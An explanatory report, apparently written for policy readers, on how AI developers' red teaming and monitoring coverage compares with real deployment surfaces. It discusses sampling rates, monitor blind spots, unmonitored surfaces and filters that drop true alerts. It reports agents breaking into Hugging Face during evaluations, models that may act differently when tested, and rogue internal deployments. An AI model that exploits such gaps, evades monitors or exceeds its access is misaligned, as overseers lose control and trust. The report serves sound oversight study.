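# Where AI developers and auditors test and monitor, compared with where AI systems are used

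## What testing and monitoring cover, and how coverage is measured

AI developers and outside auditors look for failures in AI systems mainly by red teaming and monitoring. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system with adversarial inputs or tasks to find failures before others do. Monitoring means automated or human review of what a system does while it is in use. Both take skilled people and computing power, and no organisation has enough of either to test every behaviour or read every conversation, so each has to choose where to look. It can choose by the harms it expects, such as help with a biological weapon, or by where its systems are used, and the same staff may do quite different work depending on which it chooses.

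### Red teaming and monitoring

The term "red team" comes from military war games and reached AI through cybersecurity, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). In a typical AI exercise, testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and then try one strategy after another to make it do that. Some testers work for the developer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and that the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Other testers work for outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders have mostly tested models before release and through an external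 interface, without seeing the developer's internal systems.

A red team can look for attacks that no user has yet tried. CSET stresses that a red-teaming exercise can show that a weakness exists but never that there are none, and describes the results as a snapshot under specific conditions. People still often read "we red-teamed this model" as an assurance.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any kind of measurement made once a system is in at least partial working operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Reviewing behaviour for signs of harm falls under several of these categories. Classifiers, small models that label inputs or outputs as dangerous or safe, for instance,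 do some of this review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), describes a longer process for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. A separate model reads the transcript of what the agent did and flags anything suspicious, and human reviewers then decide whether the flag matters. This monitoring is "offline", meaning that the review happens after the agent has acted, so it can limit the damage or prompt a fix but cannot stop the action.

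Monitoring can help a developer discover things that no tester thought of, such as a customer using the model in an unusual way or an agent deleting the wrong files. It doesn't cover attacks that nobody has attempted or traffic that the monitor never receives. Developers hope to find incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or took a serious unauthorised action, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, either through luck or because the problem was caught late.

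### Surfaces, threat models and gaps

A deployment surface is a distinct place where a system runs and people use it. One model may run on all of these in the same week:

- A public app: a student asks a chatbot to explain a proof.
- An API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model: a clinic's software sends in patient notes for summary.
- Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models for its own work, often before public release: an engineer hands an agent a bug in the training code.
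- A contractor platform: paid raters at an outside vendor compare two answers and mark the better one.
- A test environment: evaluators give an agent a simulated network and ask it to break in.

Safeguards used with a model in one setting are not automatically applied in others. Anthropic has disclosed that models in some of its cybersecurity evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring it applies on general release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse on contractor platforms. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

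A threat model lists the harms, attackers and settings that a test or monitor is meant to cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft build each entry from a system, an actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the impact. They play the actor as either an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

Coverage is the share of real use, or of possible harms, that testing or monitoring reaches. A coverage gap is a surface, group of users or type of harm that exists in real use but that no test or monitor reaches. Any coverage figure depends on its denominator. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. That denominator is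 products, so the figure doesn't measure the share of patients the plans protect, and having a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out. AI companies tend to use traffic as the denominator instead. Coverage of possible harms has no denominator, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Searching the list and checking the list

How thoroughly a developer has searched for the harms on its list is a separate question from whether that list and the places it chose to search match real use. People often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) distinguishes the two. Automated attackers now find more vulnerabilities than human red teamers on standard benchmarks, faster and more cheaply. Gaikwad argues that this does not make the humans dispensable, as some readers conclude, because benchmark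 designers choose the harms beforehand. An automated attacker can search that set more and more thoroughly but cannot notice that a harm is missing from it.

The paper supports the point with older cases. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines in 1993, he found that thieves had almost never broken the mathematics and had instead exploited faulty implementations and mistakes in deployment and human procedure. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients at nearly three times the rate in white patients. In both fields, repeating the original tests more carefully would have produced the same reassuring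 results. Gaikwad picked these cases because the tests had failed, so they show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Experiments on language models have begun to measure how often it occurs.

Monitoring can leave out places as well as harms. A developer may have a good monitor for a harm on the list but not run it where the harm occurs. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. Its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

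### The arithmetic of catching an event

To catch a harmful event, a developer needs the event to fall in traffic that is eligible for monitoring, needs the monitor actually to review that piece of traffic, and needs the monitor to recognise what it contains. The chance of a catch is roughly the product:

$$P(\text{catch}) \approx \text{share eligible} \times \text{share of that reviewed} \times \text{detection rate}$$

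If 90% of traffic is eligible for review, 90% of that is reviewed, and the monitor detects 80% of events in the reviewed traffic, the overall detection rate is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.65, which leaves roughly one event in three uncaught. A perfect monitor would raise the rate only to 0.81, because the other 19% of traffic would never reach it.

Human reviewers can lower the rate further. If they escalate 90% of the true flags that reach them, 0.65 drops to about 0.58. Companies estimate detection rates with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they write to include the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. GovAI notes that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass later filters and reach a person. GovAI also warns that the rates are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

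The assumption most likely to fail is that harmful events are spread across surfaces in the same proportions as traffic. Suppose a developer monitors every surface except one, which has 1% of the traffic but half of all serious events. The developer can truthfully report that 99% of traffic is eligible, but only 50% of serious events are. With the same review and detection rates as before, the chance of catching a serious event is 0.36, rather than the 0.71 calculated from the traffic figure.

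Where a developer does not review everything, it sets a sampling rate, the fraction of traffic that it picks for review. Rates can be very low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of that company document, lists 0.2% for one class of internal API traffic. At a sampling rate *s*, the chance that the sample includes at least one transcript from an episode of *n* transcripts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For *s* = 0.2%:

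| Transcripts in the episode | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that the monitor also flags one, at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 18% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 80% |

Low-rate sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find long campaigns but not short ones. A campaign must span about 350 transcripts before there is an even chance that the sample includes any of it, and much may already have happened by then.

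These figures assume that the developer picks each transcript independently at the stated rate, and that any transcript from the episode would reveal it. If either assumption is wrong, the real chance can be lower. If only 5 of the 1,000 transcripts contain anything suspicious, the effective *n* is 5 and the chance of picking one of them is 1%. If the developer samples whole sessions or users instead of single transcripts, it gets either the entire episode or none of it, and the chance stays at 0.2% however long the episode runs. The last column also assumes that the monitor's errors are independent, but a monitor that misclassifies one transcript may well misclassify all similar ones.

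*The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the chance that a monitor misses at least one action. With 99% coverage and 100 independent actions, that chance is 63%, and the paper concludes that such a monitor is structurally inadequate for agents. This conclusion holds where a single action does the damage, such as deleting a database. It is too general for other cases, because a monitor that receives 99 of an intruder's 100 actions has ample evidence to raise an alarm.

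### Two ways to spend the effort

The argument for planning by anticipated risk is that some harms are too rare and too severe to learn about from incidents. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so a billion conversations without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate of three per billion. Records of past use also can't reveal harms that depend on a new model's new capabilities, so testers have to imagine those harms first and then test for them. Anthropic follows this principle in its risk reports, which it organises by type of catastrophic risk. Planning this way can also save effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from possible impacts because their findings are then more likely to bear on real risks, and when they test a small model, they skip attacks that work only on more capable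 ones. Developers also allocate monitoring by anticipated risk, running cheap monitors broadly and keeping expensive ones for activity they already consider risky.

One reason to plan tests around real use is that a list of tests written in advance reflects its writers' predictions. CSET notes that when a company organises a red-teaming exercise, its predictions about how the model will affect the world determine who joins the team and what they test. Problems the company fails to predict will first appear in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains why more careful testing before release would not solve this: the data going into a system shift, users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and people find unintended uses. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that even a flawless evaluation before release captures only one moment in a system's life. Products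 also combine models with search engines, databases and other services, and some failures occur only in the combination. Rao and colleagues raise the possibility that models behave differently in tests than in deployment, since some can detect that they are being evaluated. If they do, more testing of the ordinary kind reveals less than it appears to. Developers can partly address these problems with production evaluations, which are tests built from real user conversations or tasks rather than invented ones.

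Much of the disagreement disappears once the harm is specified. A chatbot that flatters its users leaves thousands of minor traces, so a developer can study them instead of speculating. When a model helps someone make a pathogen, there may be no warning before a catastrophe. Agents that exceed their instructions fall in between, because they produce near misses that a developer can learn from if someone is monitoring the places where they occur. A threat model can also take account of where a system is used. Microsoft's red team asks both what a system can do and where people will apply it, because the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. The two approaches still compete for the same staff hours.

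### Kinds of evidence

In risk reports, policies and other documents, developers say what they monitor and sometimes at what rate, but outsiders can seldom verify these claims. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about offline monitoring, and judged the information too limited for outsiders to assess its overall effectiveness. Inspectors with internal access can learn more. Charnock and colleagues report that in early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. This is direct evidence that a search can find gaps before an incident exposes them, although a single pilot cannot show that the search prevented an incident.

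Counts of research papers, interviews and surveys measure attention, which may not lead to protection. Experiments can isolate one difference, such as the language of a prompt or the realism of a task, but only in a constructed setting. Records from systems in use give more direct evidence of what happens in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides them into data on how companies integrate models into products, data on how people use those products, and data on impacts and incidents. Most such records are by-products of running a service, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines under what conditions they can support claims about how well a system performs.

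An incident report proves that a gap existed on one surface at one time. It can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many similar events went unnoticed. Searches through old records can also be incomplete. When Anthropic first scanned its cybersecurity evaluations for unauthorised access, it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

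## What company documents and rules say about where testing and monitoring go

AI developers publish several kinds of documents from which outsiders can infer where they direct testing and monitoring. A safety framework lists the dangers a company tracks and the precautions it promises at each level of capability. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its test results. Risk reports, which Anthropic has published under its current policy since February 2026, assess the company's activities as a whole rather than a single model. These documents show that developers choose pre-release tests by type of harm. They divide monitoring by who is using the model, looking for different things in customers' conversations than in the work of their own agents.

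### Before release, a short list of catastrophes

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives one section to each of four threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models with access to an organisation's systems, and AI-automated research. The four come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to what its models can do. The report covers what Anthropic calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and research teams.

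OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar lists of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, which means a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend. OpenAI tracked persuasion too until April 2025, when it dropped the category and said it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind's framework therefore includes model testing for roughly the same harm that OpenAI's leaves to customer monitoring.

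A harm can be missing from the list and still get a lot of testing. Cyberattacks are not among Anthropic's four threat models, yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes them as the biggest driver of change in the document. Before release, Anthropic tested the offensive cyber abilities of its model Mythos 5, judged them a large advance and held the model back from the general public. However, cyberattacks do not have their own chapter, with a risk rating and a threshold that obliges the company to act. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

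The list also affects how much protection a released model gets. In February Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under its stricter tier, with real-time classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, vetting of users who ask for exemptions, and searches for widely available ways of defeating the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, stayed under a lighter tier that relied on the model's training to refuse harmful requests and on channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Whether a customer's question passed through a weapons classifier could therefore depend on which model the customer had picked. The difference in safeguards makes sense if the weaker model can't help much with a weapon, but it does little about harms that a weaker model can cause as easily as a stronger one.

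Microsoft's red team starts from the system and its uses, which is the first lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from their work on 100 products. Frontier developers start from a list of harms, partly because they are testing something different. A red team that receives a finished product already knows who its users are and what data it will handle. A developer about to release a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its future applications, but it can at least list harms in advance. It has less reason to rely on that list once the model has been in use for months.

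### Customers

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do, and after release the developer monitors mainly for violations. According to Anthropic, its generally released models have classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Cyber evaluators and some early-access partners get versions with weaker safeguards, because the full safeguards would interfere with their work.

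A classifier that checks one exchange at a time has trouble detecting harm spread over many exchanges, so Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) groups misuse by the people behind it. It labels each group, describes what the group did between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth the AI added. These cases are good evidence that Anthropic's monitoring detects some serious misuse, but they don't show how much of it.

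A developer can connect requests over time only if it keeps them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is moving towards 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, and that it caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer retains nothing. OpenAI honours such agreements when it monitors outside use, according to the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI, and this can limit the context its monitors have. These customers, especially hospitals and banks, may have good reasons for wanting no retention, but without it a monitor may check every request and still miss an attack spread across many of them.

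OpenAI's agent monitoring is also narrower for outside customers than it is internally. As of 29 October 2026, the monitoring for outside customers covered tool use by models above the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. For API developers, it covered tool-using requests made through one interface but not another. It can pause a conversation and alert a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Other safeguards may apply to the traffic it doesn't cover.

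A few projects search customer traffic without a list of prohibited uses. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one at OpenAI, in which reasoning models infer from users' responses whether the assistant did something wrong, and what it was. Nobody has to name the failure beforehand. The method should work best when users notice a failure and react to it. It seems less suited to failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, or ones they cannot notice.

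### Anthropic's own agents

Developers monitor their own agents with separate systems, looking more for misbehaviour by the model than by the user. Anthropic now reviews new models before giving them to its staff. thezvi welcomes this but points out that the review is much shorter than the one before public release, consists mostly of discussion among the people responsible, and draws most of its evidence from earlier versions of the model. For its unreleased Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use where controls were better.

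Once staff are using a model, two automated monitors read samples of what its agents have done. One reads only the model's output. The other reads the prompt as well, which makes it easier to judge whether an action was something the user wanted. The August Risk Report, which describes the position as of 15 July 2026, gives these rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
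|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an extra sample | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
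| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

thezvi reproduces the passage behind these figures, and it confirms the 0.2% rate. That rate applies only to a residual category, traffic that shows signs of tool use but doesn't come from the common agent programs. Quoting 0.2% as Anthropic's monitoring rate would badly understate its coverage: by the count in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about half of the text from agent programs reaches the prompt-and-output monitor at some point.

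The same blog post says that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk happened on the surface sampled at 0.2%, but this claim isn't well supported. The monitoring passage doesn't mention the incidents. Anthropic says the ones it disclosed in July happened in a third party's evaluation environment, and another happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, but doesn't give the sample's size.

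People review very little of this traffic. Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform, and that monitors flag one to two of every 1,000 transcripts. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers then read about 50 a week. If each agent produced only one transcript a day, and they may produce far more, the monitors would flag 210 to 420 transcripts a week, several times what the researchers read.

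By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's own tests, the first stage of filtering performs very well. The second cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true ones. He considers this tolerable if the losses are random, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still get caught eventually. It would be much worse if the filter kept discarding the same kind of misbehaviour.

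The monitors look for severe violations of what the user wanted, deception, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to escape observation, and anything that contributes to eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic has listed, such as poisoning the training data of a future model. thezvi would add a category for behaviour that the monitor can't explain. He also objects to Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Preparing for eight listed dangers teaches a company little about how it would handle one it hadn't listed. The objection seems right, but a company has to start with some list, and the extra 0.02% sample of all traffic gives at least a little protection if that list is bad.

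Some internal use gets no offline monitoring. Anthropic excludes some kinds of non-coding work, although it logs most of this traffic. As of the August report, the monitoring also did not cover every employee or all use of the company's most sensitive computing clusters. In April, Anthropic listed better coverage of internal monitoring as an aim, and it expanded coverage again at the end of August. Its policy also includes a longer-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and faults in training.

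### OpenAI's own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people. Seven months later CNA reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, put the eligible share of internal agent traffic at about 75% to 94%, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5.

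The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of coding traffic in March. METR and Redwood estimated a share of all agent traffic from the more powerful models, and they assessed the system on and before 21 July. If coding made up 85% of agent traffic (a number invented for this example), and OpenAI monitored 99.9% of the coding and none of the rest, coverage of agent traffic would be about 85%. That is within METR and Redwood's estimate, and the March figure would still be correct. METR and Redwood's estimate also covers only eligibility, the first term in the product that gives the chance of catching an event.

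A second finding from the same exercise comes closer to contradicting OpenAI's claim of nearly complete coverage for coding. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood found that around 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone without review between May and July. Because the finding covers a later period, it does not prove OpenAI's March figure wrong, but it suggests that the figure was a poor guide to the months that followed.

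On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new account of the system, again by way of Diario TI, listing the workloads it now covered:

- For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools.
- Most workloads of the models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.
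- All internal Codex traffic.
- The part of outside customers' tool use described earlier.

OpenAI reported this coverage by category, not as a single percentage, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Even with complete coverage, some transcripts get a more careful reading than others. Classifiers that need little computing power first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They send what they flag to a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, then to an investigating agent that can read its whole history, and on sensitive workloads to a further check against network records. OpenAI isn't yet sure that the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also forwards a random 5% of the traffic they pass as harmless. Anthropic's closest equivalent, the 0.02% sample of all traffic, is far smaller, but the two aren't directly comparable because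 Anthropic's second monitor also draws on several larger samples.

OpenAI's alerts cover less of its internal activity than its monitoring does. Only frontier training can trigger alerts to staff at any hour. OpenAI limits alerts to working hours for most other internal workloads, and has turned them off for internal Codex traffic because there are too many false alarms. Human response is therefore slowest for Codex, even though monitoring nominally covers all of its internal traffic.

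### Coverage by surface

The table shows what is public for each company. "Yes" under testing means the company tests the model before release, not that it repeats the tests on every surface.

| Company and surface | Testing before release | Monitoring | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: public products and API | Yes | Partial agent monitoring, for tool use by models above the Critical cyber threshold; no percentage | Diario TI, 29 October 2026 |
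| OpenAI: internal coding | No separate test stated | 99.9% of traffic, later all of it | OpenAI, March 2026; Diario TI, 29 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: internal agents on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | No separate test stated | 75–94% eligible | CNA, for the system up to 21 July 2026 |
| OpenAI: training and evaluations | Not applicable | Misalignment monitors off in the cyber evaluations behind the July breach of Hugging Face; by October on for all runs of the most capable models | Diario TI, July and 29 October 2026 |
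| OpenAI: contractor platforms | No separate test stated | Not among the workloads listed | Diario TI, 29 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: public products and API | Yes | Real-time classifiers on models under the stricter tier; rate of later review not stated | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Anthropic: internal agents | Short review before internal use | By sample, from 0.02% to all, with some use excluded | thezvi, for 15 July 2026 |
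| Anthropic: evaluations | Not applicable | By sample after the fact, with some in real time; since August a real-time classifier on internal cyber evaluations | Anthropic, 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic: contractor platforms | No separate test stated | No biological classifiers for eleven months | The Next Web, May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: public products and API | Yes | No rate in its framework | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
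| Google DeepMind: internal agents | Safety review of large internal deployments once a model reaches an AI-research threshold | No published account known to GovAI | Google DeepMind, September 2025; GovAI |

A company may be monitoring in places where the table shows a gap. Google DeepMind, for example, may monitor its internal agents as closely as OpenAI and Anthropic do without publishing the numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have more visible gaps partly because they have disclosed more, so anyone who used this table to rank the three companies would count that disclosure against them.

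### What outside reviewers examine

Outside testers have usually examined a particular model or product. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says that CAISI had early access to study the design, then red-teamed the released product and found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would probably have missed this, since the weakness lay in how the product's parts fitted together. But the exercise covered one product, and CAISI had no reason to look at how OpenAI's own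 staff used agents.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were releasing anything. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and private information on how staff used AI and how the company monitored it. METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

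A review tied to a release misses models that the company never releases and anything that happens inside the company between launches. For example, it would miss Anthropic's Model 2, which Anthropic intends to keep for internal use, while a company-wide assessment would include it. METR plans to repeat the exercise late in 2026, which should show whether coverage is improving.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its pilot. Any company could have left without announcement before approving the release of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR noted the redactions only where it thought they greatly affected its conclusions. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which is one reason the pilot fills in so little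 of the table. METR learned something about monitoring at Google, but its summary gives no rate for any single company. However, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though they did have that right for some of METR's earlier evaluations.

The later exercise at OpenAI examined a single company in more depth. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. An outside estimate of coverage exists because they tested the monitoring system itself. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose any redactions. OpenAI was already expanding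 the system during the visit, so the estimate describes an arrangement that was being replaced.

Reviews of a company's written risk assessment fall somewhere between these models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* deals with one part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic shared private evidence for it, including an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for faster AI research. The reviewers could check Anthropic's argument about the risk it had chosen to write about. The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a section on how to select outside reviewers, what access they get and what a review should contain. thezvi notes that the trust that can request an outside review had not requested one for the August report.

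### What the law asks developers to examine

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

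SB 53 therefore addresses a specific surface, but only for catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, through one of a few routes such as weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A developer must consider whether its agents could cause such an incident, but it doesn't have to monitor any particular share of what they do. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check coverage.

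Anthropic's risk reports also don't fully describe what it does under SB 53. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

SB 53 does not clearly cover contractor platforms. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exclusion seems to apply to paid raters and outside evaluators. Their work arguably counts as the developer's internal use, since it serves the developer's own research, but the statute doesn't specify whether it does.

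The European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks from development, release and use, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice names four risks they should always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies already use similar lists, so the code mostly reinforces their existing choices about where to test and monitor, though it adds a commitment to keep gathering evidence after release.

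Separate duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once these rules take effect, the provider of such a system will have to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. These duties depend on where a system is used, and they are the closest the Act comes to requiring monitoring that covers real use. The monitoring duty falls on the system's provider, which is often not the company that built the underlying model, and it doesn't apply to the many applications outside the high-risk list.

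EU law is weaker on what happens inside a developer. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Its recitals say the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 might stay outside the Act while the company uses it only for its own research. A provider that releases a model must consider risks from the model's development, which gives regulators some influence over internal work, but less directly than in California.

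Much of the outside testing at the federal level in the United States has been done by agreement. OpenAI says that its arrangements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are voluntary, and that CAISI's evaluations of its models cover cyber, chemical and biological risks and other national security matters. OpenAI and CAISI chose to extend this work to the security of ChatGPT Agent.

Neither the California statute nor the EU Act sets a minimum sampling rate for a developer's internal agents. Their coverage is least clear for contractor platforms and outside test environments. Their duties also do little to address harms from ordinary chatbots that are neither catastrophic nor part of a high-risk use, although consumer protection and other general laws still apply.

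## What paper counts, interviews and surveys show about attention to real use

Developers rarely publish how they divide staff or money between testing models and studying them in use, so researchers have tried to infer the split from companies' published papers and from interviews with people who write adversarial tests. Both sources suggest that testing concentrates on the model in isolation. That choice is defensible, but it leaves a lot of work to the organisations that deploy AI. In one vendor's survey, many of these organisations had not decided who should do it.

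### Counting papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) later published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access*, with the same sample and much the same conclusions.

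To find the safety papers, the authors first kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "alignment", which removed about half. They then used a language model to check from the title and abstract whether each remaining paper was a safety paper, and to assign it to one of eight categories. They split credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

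These categories don't divide the papers neatly into work done before and after deployment. The authors define alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, as pre-deployment work, and they treat most testing and evaluation the same way. Another category covers risks after deployment, such as addictive products and the use of models for phishing. To check the testing category, the authors asked two language models how many of its papers dealt substantively with deployment, for instance through user studies or live monitoring. The models estimated only about 15% to 35%, a rough range because both left many papers unclassified.

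Since each paper could have only one category, several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, ended up under alignment. The authors therefore ran a separate keyword search for eight high-risk topics across all the generative AI papers. That search is the source of their most prominent result, that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with these topics. After the split of credit for joint work, the companies had 1,527 papers in total and the universities 3,578. Dividing the count for each topic by those totals gives these shares:

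| Topic | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations (invented answers) | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
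| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Companies gave proportionally less attention than universities to medicine, misinformation and finance, but about twice as much to accuracy. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and sycophancy. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. They attribute the gaps in company research partly to commercial incentives, but those can't fully explain a gap shared by universities, which don't sell chatbots. Universities may lack the data to study these topics, because outside researchers seldom see how people use these products.

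Moderation and filtering, the safeguards that companies put around a released model, are closer to monitoring, and the authors found only four papers on them in the whole database.

### From papers to effort

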